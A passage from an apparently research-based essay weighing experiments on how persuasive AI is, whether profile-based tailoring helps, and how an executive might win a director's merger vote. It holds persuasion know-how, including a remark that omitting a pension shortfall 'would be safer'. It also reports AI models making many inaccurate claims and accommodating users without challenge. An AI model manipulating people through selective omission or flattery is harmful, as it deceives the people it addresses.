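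Other studies compare AI with human writers, so they can't isolate the effect of tailoring. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed 400 people adverts that either an AI or a human expert had tailored to their openness or neuroticism. People chose the AI's advert 51.1% of the time and the human's 48.9%. This suggests that AI can replace the expert who writes personality-matched adverts, but because both adverts were tailored, it doesn't show whether the matching had any effect.

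The research literature is less useful for judging tailoring than its size suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that directly compared AI with humans, with 17,422 participants in total, and found no overall difference in persuasiveness. Only one of the seven, the GPT-4 debate experiment, used tailoring.

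### The 0.43-point estimate

The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the AI's position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers tried three ways of tailoring:

- They gave the model the participant's starting opinion, along with the participant's own written explanation of it.
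- They trained models on past conversations, about half of which came with that information and nine further facts, such as age, party and how much the participant cared about the issue.
- They had a second model pick the most promising of 12 or 20 draft replies at each turn, and let it see the participant's information in about half of the conversations.

Across all three methods, tailoring added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point in any study. The average version of the AI moved people by 9.4 points, so tailoring accounted for less than a twentieth of the effect. Instructing the models to use facts and evidence added much more.

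An effect this small would be invisible in most of the other experiments. Suppose that people's final answers, after allowing for where they started, have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.43 points, a study would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 0.43² ≈ 34,000

people in each group. When a small study does report a significant gain from tailoring, either the true gain in that setting is much larger than 0.43 or luck has inflated the estimate. Null results from small studies are just as uninformative about gains of this size. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored AI messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, which is what one would expect to see if the true gain were half a point.

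The 0.43-point estimate covers only conversations, in which participants soon tell even the untailored AI what they think. They exchanged an average of seven turns with it, and someone who opposes a policy will usually explain why by the second or third. The estimate therefore measures the added effect of knowing a person's opinion and reasons in advance, beyond what she reveals while talking. The writer of a memo can't adjust it as the reader responds, so advance knowledge could matter more there.

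### Ratings, opinions and money

Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers measured. Asking people how persuasive they found a message is easy, but Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings may overstate its real effect. The iPhone experiments have this problem, because an extravert can enjoy the lively advert more without wanting the phone more.

Ratings can also fail to show an effect. Caffier and colleagues, whose charity posts illustrated the harm a mismatch can do in the previous section, also compared correctly tailored posts with generic ones. In their first experiment, correct tailoring did not significantly change donations. In the second, readers gave 13.7% of a ten-cent bonus to tailored posts and 11.1% to generic ones, a significant gain of about a quarter of a cent per post. Yet the same readers rated the AI's tailored and generic posts almost equally persuasive,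 at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

It isn't clear why the second experiment found a gain from tailoring and the first did not. The difference may be due to chance. The researchers used the same AI-written posts in both, so the AI hadn't become better at tailoring. The human-written posts were new. Ordinary Americans competed for prizes by writing them for people of their own age group, sex, politics and religiosity. That might explain a gain for the human posts, but the benefit of tailoring did not differ detectably between human and AI writers.

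The largest recent gain appears in both ratings and opinions, but it comes from the smallest study. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the headset passed their heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot. Before participants knew about this, they rated the sensing chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Across all the conversations, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's view on a seven-point scale. People moved towards that view in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

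Converted to a 100-point scale, a shift of 0.57 would be nearly 10 points, more than twenty times the estimate from the 76,977-person study. The interval on that scale runs from about 1 to 18, so the true effect could be far smaller. The cause of the shift is also unclear. Turning sensing off removed both the body data and an instruction to infer the person's state and adapt the chatbot's tone. The sensing chatbot also asked fewer questions, with a question mark in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% without sensing. A chatbot that asserted more might have done as well without sensors.

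The researchers ran a small pretest to separate the effect of the data from that of the instruction. Judges noticed emotional adaptation in 99.6% of cases when the chatbot had both the data and the instruction, and in 15.1% when it had only the instruction. The pretest didn't measure whether anyone found the adapted replies more persuasive, or whether the chatbot had read the person's emotions correctly.

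The next table collects the experiments that compared tailored with untailored messages and measured something other than a rating.

| Experiment | People | Information about the recipient | Outcome | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 in all; 150 debates in each GPT-4 group | Six demographic and political facts | Agreement after a debate, 1 to 5 | Odds 48.7% higher (−2.9% to +127.6%) |
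| Hackenburg and Margetts | Online sample, leaning liberal | One to nine demographic and political attributes | Support for a policy, in percentage points | −1.4 points, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Starting opinion and reasons; in some tests, nine further facts | Agreement after a conversation, 0 to 100 | +0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | 658 | Age, sex, politics, religiosity | Share of a ten-cent bonus donated | No significant gain |
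| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | 642 | The same | The same | +2.6 percentage points, significant |
| Yazan and colleagues | 407 | Job or studies, hobbies | Loss of confidence in experts, 0 to 100 | −7 points (about −13.6 to −0.5) |
| Wei and colleagues | 24 | Heart rate and pupil size | Shift towards the chatbot's view, seven-point scale | +0.57 points (0.06 to 1.07) |

What each experiment compared tailoring with explains more of the disagreement than the outcome it measured. Every experiment in this table measured opinions or money, yet the results range from a clear loss to a large gain.

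### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Age and party are weak guides to what a person is like, so perhaps the AI in the null results had too little information. Hackenburg and Margetts tested a version of this idea by varying the number of attributes. Each additional attribute changed the effect by 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero, and messages built on nine attributes did no better than messages built on one. They cite a 2023 *PNAS* study by Tappin and colleagues as the most extensive earlier test. In that study, targeting on a single attribute helped on one issue, and adding more attributes did not help.

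Adding more facts of the same kind may not be the right test of tailoring, though. Someone who knows that the director in the merger example is a woman, a graduate and a moderate still doesn't know that she worries about pensions. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that a model may also misjudge what members of a group believe, or treat them all as holding the group's most common opinion. A message written for "a Democrat over 60" could then annoy many people who fit that description.

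The result of the 76,977-person study is harder to attribute to thin data, because its models often had the participant's own explanation of her view. This is close to what the executive knows about the director, and tailoring to it still added less than a point. The main counterargument, as already mentioned, is that the untailored AI could pick up the same information by talking to her.

How the AI uses the information also matters. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the assistant announced that it was drawing on the person's background, and tailoring made its answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget in question. Yazan and colleagues suspect that the extra material diluted the argument or made the attempt to persuade too obvious. When they adjusted for length and readability, the harm from tailoring was no longer significant. But tailoring had changed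 both, so the adjustment can't settle the matter.

By contrast, readers barely noticed GPT-4's tailoring in the four-issue experiment. They were only 4.3 percentage points more likely to say a tailored message would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to them than to say so of a generic one. So both conspicuous and faint tailoring have failed to beat a generic message. Changing the substance may be more promising. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI matched its explanations to the criteria users applied to a decision. Users agreed with its advice more often in two of three tasks.

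### When the plain message is already strong

Tailoring can help only to the extent that people differ in which message persuades them most, so even perfect data about them wouldn't help if the same message worked best on everyone.

Suppose a persuader has two messages and an audience split evenly between two types of people. Message A moves the first type by 8 points and the second by 6. Message B moves the first type by 5 and the second by 7. Sending A to everyone moves the audience by an average of 7 points, and sending each person the message that works better on them moves it by 7.5. Either message works well on its own, and perfect tailoring adds half a point to the effect of the better one.

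If the profile identifies a person's type correctly with probability *p*, the average effect of tailoring becomes

5.5 + 2*p*,

which beats the plain strategy only when *p* is above 75%. The previous section's 58% for a single personality trait falls well short of that. The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles the four-issue experiment, where tailored messages beat mismatched ones and lost to generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts also cite research suggesting that political messages tend to move different groups in broadly similar ways. If so, a profile usually has little to exploit.

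Tailoring has more room to improve a message that is weak without it, and the two experiments with the largest estimated gains both kept the AI's messages very short. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and without the personal facts it did not detectably beat human debaters. Wei and colleagues limited their chatbot to two sentences per reply. An AI with so little space can't present much evidence, so choosing the one point that suits the listener may matter more than it would in a message of several paragraphs, which could include that point among others.

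No experiment in the table varied both the length of the AI's replies and its access to personal data, so this remains a guess. The 76,977-person study is some evidence against it. It included some very weak models, whose untailored arguments left plenty of room for improvement, yet the gain from tailoring was similarly small in every part of the study. But a very weak model is probably also bad at tailoring.

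### What tailoring's defenders say

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers on the iPhone experiments, wrote a letter warning against treating the four-issue null result as conclusive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed, objecting only that they had never called it conclusive. They had tested one model with one way of instructing it, and they expected later work to find benefits from AI tailoring.

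Teeny and Matz's more substantial argument, as Yazan and colleagues summarize it, is that tailoring to a trait should work only if the trait matters at least somewhat to the person. A woman who rarely thinks about her age won't find a message more convincing because it suits people of her age. Tailoring should therefore use richer psychological characteristics, such as personality or moral values. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026) similarly defines the practice as fitting a message to an individual's unique preferences and needs, which goes well beyond the tailoring in most of these experiments.

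Some evidence suggests that tailoring makes messages more persuasive. Matz and colleagues report that tailored messages were more influential across their full set of studies, which had 1,788 participants and covered consumer products, exercise and climate policy. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) report three studies of political adverts fitted to personality. The adverts kept their advantage over non-targeted ones even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. They describe the benefits of microtargeting as "well-established", which is hard to reconcile with the null results on measured opinions.

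The argument is plausible, but the better traits are also harder to learn. Matz and colleagues had their participants fill in a 30-item personality questionnaire. The executive can't ask the director to do that, and models that infer personality from what people say are often wrong. He can find out her age and party with near certainty, but Teeny and Matz expect those facts to be useless. Moral values are also hard to learn. Hackenburg and colleagues told some of their models to present the issue in terms of the listener's core moral values, and these models were less persuasive than models with no particular strategy. The test is imperfect, because the models had to guess the listeners' values.

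Tailoring can reduce persuasion even with a newer model. Yazan and colleagues used GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off, and found that tailoring made it less persuasive. The defenders can still point out that models have improved since the 76,977-person study, which ended in May 2025 and whose most advanced systems were GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. But Hackenburg and Margetts were too generous in suggesting that their own null result might be a "lower bound" on what AI tailoring could do, because that would mean later attempts could only do better.

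A fairer test of what Teeny and Matz propose would give a current model someone's own account of her past decisions and have it write her a single message. The test would compare that message with the best one the same model could write without the account. It would exclude conversation, since the model could learn about her from her replies. None of these experiments made that comparison.

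## Persuasion that does not depend on a profile

An AI can be very persuasive without knowing anything about the person it is talking to. In the 76,977-person study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models with no personal information moved people by 8.5 points on average, and tailoring added less than half a point. So the executive in the merger example could skip the profile and have an AI argue for the purchase. Whether that would work better than arguing for it himself depends on how persuasive an AI is compared with a capable person.

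### AI against debaters and canvassers

The largest test of this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader. The researchers did not tell them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Everyone rated their view of the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive conversations typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

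The first two experiments included 132 ordinary people from an online survey site, 87 people who had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament, and 56 debaters with world-championship experience. The third brought in 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

The researchers tried hard to give the experts a fair chance. Experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses. The debaters each held about five practice conversations, though nobody told them how persuasive they had been. The canvassers earned £140 an hour plus prizes and had a week to prepare.

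The AI still beat the elite debaters, by 4.6 points in the pooled analysis and by 6.0 in the one experiment where they competed without coaching. It beat the canvassers by 5.9 points (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5). The canvassers were persuasive, moving people 6.9 points further than the control conversation did, but the AI moved people almost twice as far. Among people who started out opposed, 48% ended up on the AI's side, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

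No individual human did better than the AI, and the researchers could not detect any difference in persuasiveness among the elite debaters, so hiring a better debater would not have closed the gap. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

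The fourth experiment measured donations. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who did donate gave more. But persuading someone to give away a pound they have just received for filling in a survey is easier than persuading a director to change their vote on a merger.

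*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two survey experiments in which chatbots were only about as persuasive as traditional campaign methods. The chatbots cost less, at an estimated $48 to $75 per voter compared with $100. That saving matters to a campaign, but hardly at all to someone who needs only one person's vote.

### Thirty-seven claims against twelve

The AI wrote far more than its human opponents and replied almost instantly. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers added a slowed-down AI to the second experiment, which had to match the elite debaters' average message length and take about as long to reply. Its competitors included 43 elite debaters who had by then been coached. The table compares each persuader with the full-speed AI in the same experiment.

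| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind full-speed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| AI at full speed | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

When the AI was held to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Its claim density, the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation, fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. After the researchers controlled for it, they detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

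Participants' ratings fit this explanation. They rated the slower AI's arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale and felt they had learned about 12 points less. Their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell by only about half as much, and the slower AI, though less persuasive, seemed more human to them. However, the restriction changed the length of the messages, the wait and the number of claims together. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but no one varied the number of claims alone.

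Hackenburg and colleagues had already found the same pattern in the 76,977-person study, in which they randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Presenting plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the models to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. Differences in claim density explained 44% of the variability in persuasion across all the versions of the AI.

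A figure of 0.30 points per claim can't hold indefinitely. At that rate, losing 25 claims should have cost the slowed AI 7.5 points, but it lost only 4.2. Later claims are probably worth less than earlier ones. If each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, the two AI conditions imply

4.2 / log₂(37/12) ≈ 2.6 points per doubling.

By that rule, going from 6 claims to 12 would help as much as going from 12 to 24. The calculation is rough, because it uses only two conditions and because two studies disagree about the rate. But it suggests that a persuader who can't deliver 37 claims could still get much of the effect from the first dozen.

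It is still unclear why the number of claims matters, and the answer affects how useful a profile is. Each claim may add a little weight, or people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. A longer list may also be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. If so, a persuader who already knew that argument could leave out the rest, and the executive could replace 30 claims with two good ones about borrowing and pensions. The small gains from tailoring described in the previous section count somewhat against this last explanation.

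### False claims persuade too

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The number of accurate claims alone predicted a persuader's success less well than the total number of claims. Participants were also very poor at noticing errors. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the participant's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was 0.05.

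The methods that made AI more persuasive in the 76,977-person study also tended to make it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of AI claims as accurate overall. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, they rated 62% of claims as accurate when it was instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other strategies. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

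This doesn't mean that lying helps. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

The executive therefore gains nothing from falsehood itself, and false claims carry a risk for him that the experiments did not measure. Participants read quickly and alone about a policy they would never have to answer for. The director can ask the company's lawyers or finance staff to check a figure before she votes, and the executive's name is on the memo. Leaving out the pension shortfall would be safer for him, and a long list of correct facts would make the omission harder to notice.

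### Changing an opinion and getting an action

Claim density predicts changes in opinion, but it may be a poor predictor of whether people act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

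The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the worst at getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the other strategies was the best at getting signatures, at 23.7 points. Versions of the model that changed more opinions did not get detectably more people to sign. The changes in opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

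A different kind of fact may still help get people to act. In the donation experiment, the researchers instructed Claude to explain what a donation achieves, such as its measurable results for the charity. But the experiment did not include an AI using a different strategy, so it cannot show how much those facts contributed.

If the same division holds for a director, the right approach depends on whether she already favours the merger. If she thinks it is a bad idea, more facts might change her mind. If she favours it but hesitates to break with the four directors who oppose it, more facts will probably achieve little. People give up almost nothing by signing a petition, though, so petition-signing is weak evidence of what would get her past that hesitation.

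### How long the effect lasts

When recontacted in September 2026, 2,782 participants from the three policy experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* re-rated the issues they had discussed between five and ten months earlier.

| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

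Months later, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and AI's lead over them had shrunk to 1.5 points. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance but not this follow-up, so it is somewhat weaker evidence. Still, it makes it less likely that people were only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since there would then be little reason for any effect to last that long.

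The effect on donations didn't last even that long. About four and a half months after the conversation, participants received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

In an earlier follow-up, from the 76,977-person study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. The studies used different models, issues and people, so the figures do not form a single curve, but together they suggest that much of the effect fades early.

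For a single decision, fading matters only if it happens before the decision. A director who votes the next morning would still feel most of the effect, while a month's delay could remove more than half of it. The executive could also return to the subject every week, which the experiments did not test. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect, strengthen it or annoy people.

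### Across a table

All of these results showing AI to be more persuasive than people come from text conversations between strangers, with paid participants who had agreed to take part. The executive would more likely ask an AI to prepare his arguments and then deliver them himself, in a meeting with someone who has known him for years.

Typing slowed the human persuaders more than speaking would have. A debater who sends 54 words after 95 seconds produces about 34 words a minute. The software also prevented human persuaders from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), people talked aloud with an AI, and the two sides together produced about 1,310 words in just over ten minutes, or roughly 126 words a minute. A person can therefore make far more claims in the same time by speaking than by typing. But someone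 who speaks the AI's arguments still can't present 300 words in under a second, so he would not gain the AI's main advantage over people.

An AI can also persuade people by speaking. In an experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, most of the 616 participants spent about ten minutes talking aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, while the rest only recorded their own views. The researchers limited the AI to short replies and told it which position to maintain, but never told it to persuade anyone. When it maintained that feminism had not gone far enough, it moved people 0.96 points towards that view on a scale from 0 to 10. When it took the opposite position, it moved them 0.38 points. The experiment did not compare speech with text or test what happens when a person delivers an AI's arguments.

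In the study, the model argued one side much better than the other. It addressed the stated reasons of people who disagreed with it in 83% of conversations when it defended the "not far enough" position, but in only 24.5% when it defended the "too far" position, where it more often hedged or changed the subject. Yet participants rated it about equally persuasive on both sides. An executive who rehearses with an AI could therefore come away with a convincing case for a merger that leaves a director's objection to the borrowing unanswered. He can check for this by writing down her objections first and looking for an answer to each.

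The other result concerns flattery. In most conversations, the AI avoided really challenging the user, and it was especially accommodating when it had no position to defend. People enjoyed those conversations more and felt that the AI shared their views, but this behaviour was not associated with how far their opinions moved. The researchers did not assign it at random, so the result is only suggestive. Even so, it gives the executive little reason to prepare compliments.

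The closest test of AI preparation is the coaching condition in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The debaters used a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have said at key moments. They still finished 4.1 points behind the full-speed AI, compared with 6.0 for elite debaters without coaching.

At face value, coaching closed about a third of the gap. But the two figures come from separate experiments, each with its own AI comparison, and the researchers did not randomly choose which debaters to coach. Some of the improvement could come from experience, or from a difference between the AI models in the two experiments. The tie with the slowed-down AI is more informative. When both sides had about the same time and space, the AI did no better than a well-prepared expert. AI preparation may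 therefore add little for an executive who is a skilled advocate and has a week to prepare, and more for one who lacks both the skill and the time.

Preparation could still help him. An AI can search the deal documents for the dozen facts that best support the purchase, list the objections a sceptical director might raise and play her in a rehearsal. It can also warn him which of his claims are wrong. Unlike the debaters, who had to compose every message themselves during the conversation, the executive can bring notes to the meeting.

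He can also put the arguments in writing, which should preserve more of the AI's advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a single 200-word message moved people by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did, about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model. The conversations may have done better partly because they contained more information. A ten-page memo could hold more than 37 claims, but no result here shows whether a reader would take in that many without being able to ask questions.

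The executive could come closest to the setting of the experiments by offering the whole board a chatbot that has the deal documents and argues for the merger. It would reply at full speed and at length. The director would have to be willing to spend a quarter of an hour with it, and she would know who had provided it. Participants in the experiments had no history with any of the persuaders, and the researchers caution that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts. If the director trusts the executive, he may do better to talk to her himself.

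## Whether average results apply to one person

The executive in the merger example could accept every result so far and still want the profile. The experiments measured what tailoring does to large groups on average, while he needs to persuade one director. His argument might run as follows:

1. The experiments gave the AI too little information about each person.
2. With a deep profile, an AI can predict which argument will move this director.
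3. He can spend far more on her than a campaign can spend on each of a million voters.
4. Tailoring can therefore gain him far more than it gains on average.

The conclusion also needs an assumption that he hasn't stated, which is that people differ in which argument moves them most.

### What an average leaves open

Suppose the director's support for the merger would be 58 out of 100 after a tailored memo and 52 after a plain one. The effect of tailoring on her is 6 points. She will read only one memo before she decides, so nobody can observe both numbers. *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) describes this as a missing-data problem. Sending her the second memo afterwards doesn't help, because she will already have read the first.

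Experiments measure the effect of tailoring by comparing the averages of two groups. An average gain of less than half a point, as in the largest study of tailoring, could mean that one person in a hundred gained 43 points and the rest gained nothing, or that 52% of people gained 10 points and 48% lost 10. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) presents sets of graphs in which very different individual effects have the same average.

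The executive is right that a small average doesn't cap the effect on the director, but a small average also gives him no reason to expect a large one. If he knows nothing relevant that sets her apart from the participants, the average is still his best estimate for her. If the 52-to-48 pattern is correct, he has a nearly even chance of making things worse.

Averages are especially easy to misread when the outcome is yes or no, like a vote. Gelman and colleagues describe a doctor who expected a drug to raise survival by 25 percentage points, which they illustrate with a rise from 30% to 55%. Of 1,000 patients, 300 might live either way, 450 might die either way, and the drug might save the other 250, so no patient would get a 25-point benefit. The average would be the same if the drug saved 350 people and killed 100. Similarly, a memo that raises the share of yes votes by 5 points changes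 some people's votes, possibly in both directions, and leaves the rest unchanged.

A profile can narrow this down by replacing the average over everyone with the average over people like her. *Causal Inference* (2025) gives the standard definition of this quantity, the conditional average treatment effect:

E{Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x}

Here Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without the treatment, and X is what the persuader knows about the person. If X is age and party, thousands of people have the same age and party as the director, and researchers can measure how they respond. But if X is ten years of her speeches and emails, nobody else matches her, so the AI has to decide which people resemble her in the ways that matter, and researchers cannot check its choice by experimenting on her.

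Researchers can at least use large experiments to look for signs that individual effects vary. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points without tailoring, and the effect of tailoring has a standard deviation of 10 points and is unrelated to the opinions people would hold without it. Tailoring would then widen the spread of opinions to √(20² + 10²) ≈ 22.4 points, which a study with tens of thousands of people could detect. But if tailoring mostly moved people at the extremes towards the middle, the spread might not widen at all.

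### Whether more data would help

The executive's first premise is largely true. Most of the experiments gave the AI only a few facts about each person, such as age and party, and none gave it anything like the director's ten years of speeches, votes and emails. The main counterevidence from persuasion research is that tailoring added little even when the AI had people's own reasons for their opinions.

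Research on digital twins raises a further doubt. A digital twin is a language model given a large amount of information about a real person and prompted to answer questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. Answering the questions took almost two and a half hours on average. The researchers then invited these people back for 19 new studies and compared 1,784 people with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article.

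The next table compares the twins with models that were given less information. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the two answers, with distance measured as a share of the answer scale. The correlation measures how well the model predicted which people would give higher answers than others.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
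| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with the language model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The language model did almost as well with no personal information as with all of it. Going from 14 facts to more than 500 answers raised accuracy by 0.002, a difference that chance could easily explain. The correlation improved more clearly but stayed low.

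These results make it harder to attribute the null results on tailoring to limited data. But a questionnaire doesn't record a person's past decisions. The director's written reasons for opposing an earlier acquisition are much closer to the question the executive cares about than her answers to a personality test would be. Peng and colleagues also tested only one way of building a twin, and found that performance varied across topics and people.

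### Predicting what will move her

Other digital-twin results look far more favorable to the second premise. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) summarizes two of them. In work by Park and colleagues, models given real people's interviews and survey answers reproduced those people's answers to other survey questions 86% as well as the people themselves did when asked again. A second set of twins, which Peng and colleagues later tested, reached 71.7% accuracy, or about 88% of people's own consistency.

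A lot of the accuracy in such figures has nothing to do with the individual. Random answers can score 0.629 on this kind of measure, as the table shows. Peng and colleagues also note that Park and colleagues calculated their correlation across questions for each person. A model can do well on that test by predicting which things most people like more. To tell one person from another, it has to predict who will give a higher answer to the same question, and the correlation of 0.197 measures this ability.

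The executive also needs to predict what would change the director's mind. An AI could correctly predict that she will say she dislikes debt and still be unable to predict what would make her accept some. The twins with 71.7% accuracy reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects researchers tested them on.

Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, come closer to the task of choosing a message for one person. They used data from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30, who each rated ten messages about quitting. A model received a person's profile and seven of those ratings, then predicted the other three on a five-point scale. The best models predicted 45% to 49% of the ratings exactly, depending on whether the question was about the message's content or how much it would help. Models without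 the person's earlier ratings reached at most 39%.

The best models' agreement with the smokers' actual ratings was only about 0.24 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that agreement may come from learning how people use the rating scale. If someone has called seven messages "very good", a model can safely guess that she will say the same about the eighth, but that guess doesn't help anyone choose between messages. The smokers rated how helpful each message would be, but nobody measured whether the predicted favourites made them more likely to quit.

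Models given a smoker's age, habits and motivation, but not her earlier ratings, made predictions barely better than chance. Adding seven of those ratings improved the predictions. Similarly, a record of how the director responded to earlier memos may be more useful than a description of her character.

### Whether people respond differently at all

Research on election adverts counts against the executive's unstated assumption. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, looked for differences in how people responded to campaign adverts during the 2016 US presidential election. In 29 weeks between March and November, they randomly assigned Americans to watch either recent campaign adverts or a car-insurance advert. Participants then rated the candidates from 1 to 5 and said how they intended to vote. The study covered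 49 political adverts, 59 experimental comparisons and 34,000 people.

The adverts moved ratings by an average of 0.05 points in the intended direction, and vote choice by a statistically insignificant 0.7 percentage points. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects across experiments was 0.07 points for ratings and 2 percentage points for votes. Attack adverts worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts. Coppock and colleagues conclude that the effects are small across groups as well as on average, and that campaigns should think carefully before paying to tailor adverts.

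*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) extends the claim beyond election adverts. It argues, from a series of randomized experiments, that persuasive information moves people on both sides of an issue in the same direction and by about the same amount. It describes backfire, in which an argument pushes people further from its conclusion, as "rare to nonexistent". If this is true of the director too, the executive should test several memos on strangers and send her the one that persuades them most.

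The evidence from the adverts is weaker for individuals than it first appears. Coppock and colleagues divided people only by party and by whether they lived in a battleground state. Republicans and Democrats can respond alike on average even if responses vary greatly within each party. The researchers did not measure personality, moral values or interest in politics, because they spent their budget on many short surveys, and they explicitly decline to claim that everyone responds alike. One of their four formal tests found that changes in candidate ratings varied between groups. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic adverts than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans showed no such pattern.

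Five political scientists raised broader objections to the book in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, 2023), the transcript of an online discussion. Jamie Druckman asked how often persuaders still send the kind of general messages the book studies, now that so many target their messages. He also noted that Coppock does not examine how people differ in their motivation and ability to think about a message. Eunji Kim and John Sides argued that most real political messages come with group cues (signals about which side supports a position) and that the book leaves these out. Sides showed polling in which the parties had moved apart on many issues. Andrew Little replied that this might happen because partisans see different information, in which case both the polling and the book could be right.

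Diana Mutz raised the objection most relevant to the director. She said that information may be new to some people and familiar to others, or may concern aspects of a policy that only some of them care about. For example, a paragraph on the pension shortfall may have no effect on a director who has already read the accounts.

Average effects near zero can also hide effects on particular groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* makes this argument about social media, citing a field experiment that found no average effect but found differences in mobilization between subgroups. The concern is reasonable, but researchers who search enough subgroups after a null result will usually find a difference somewhere by chance.

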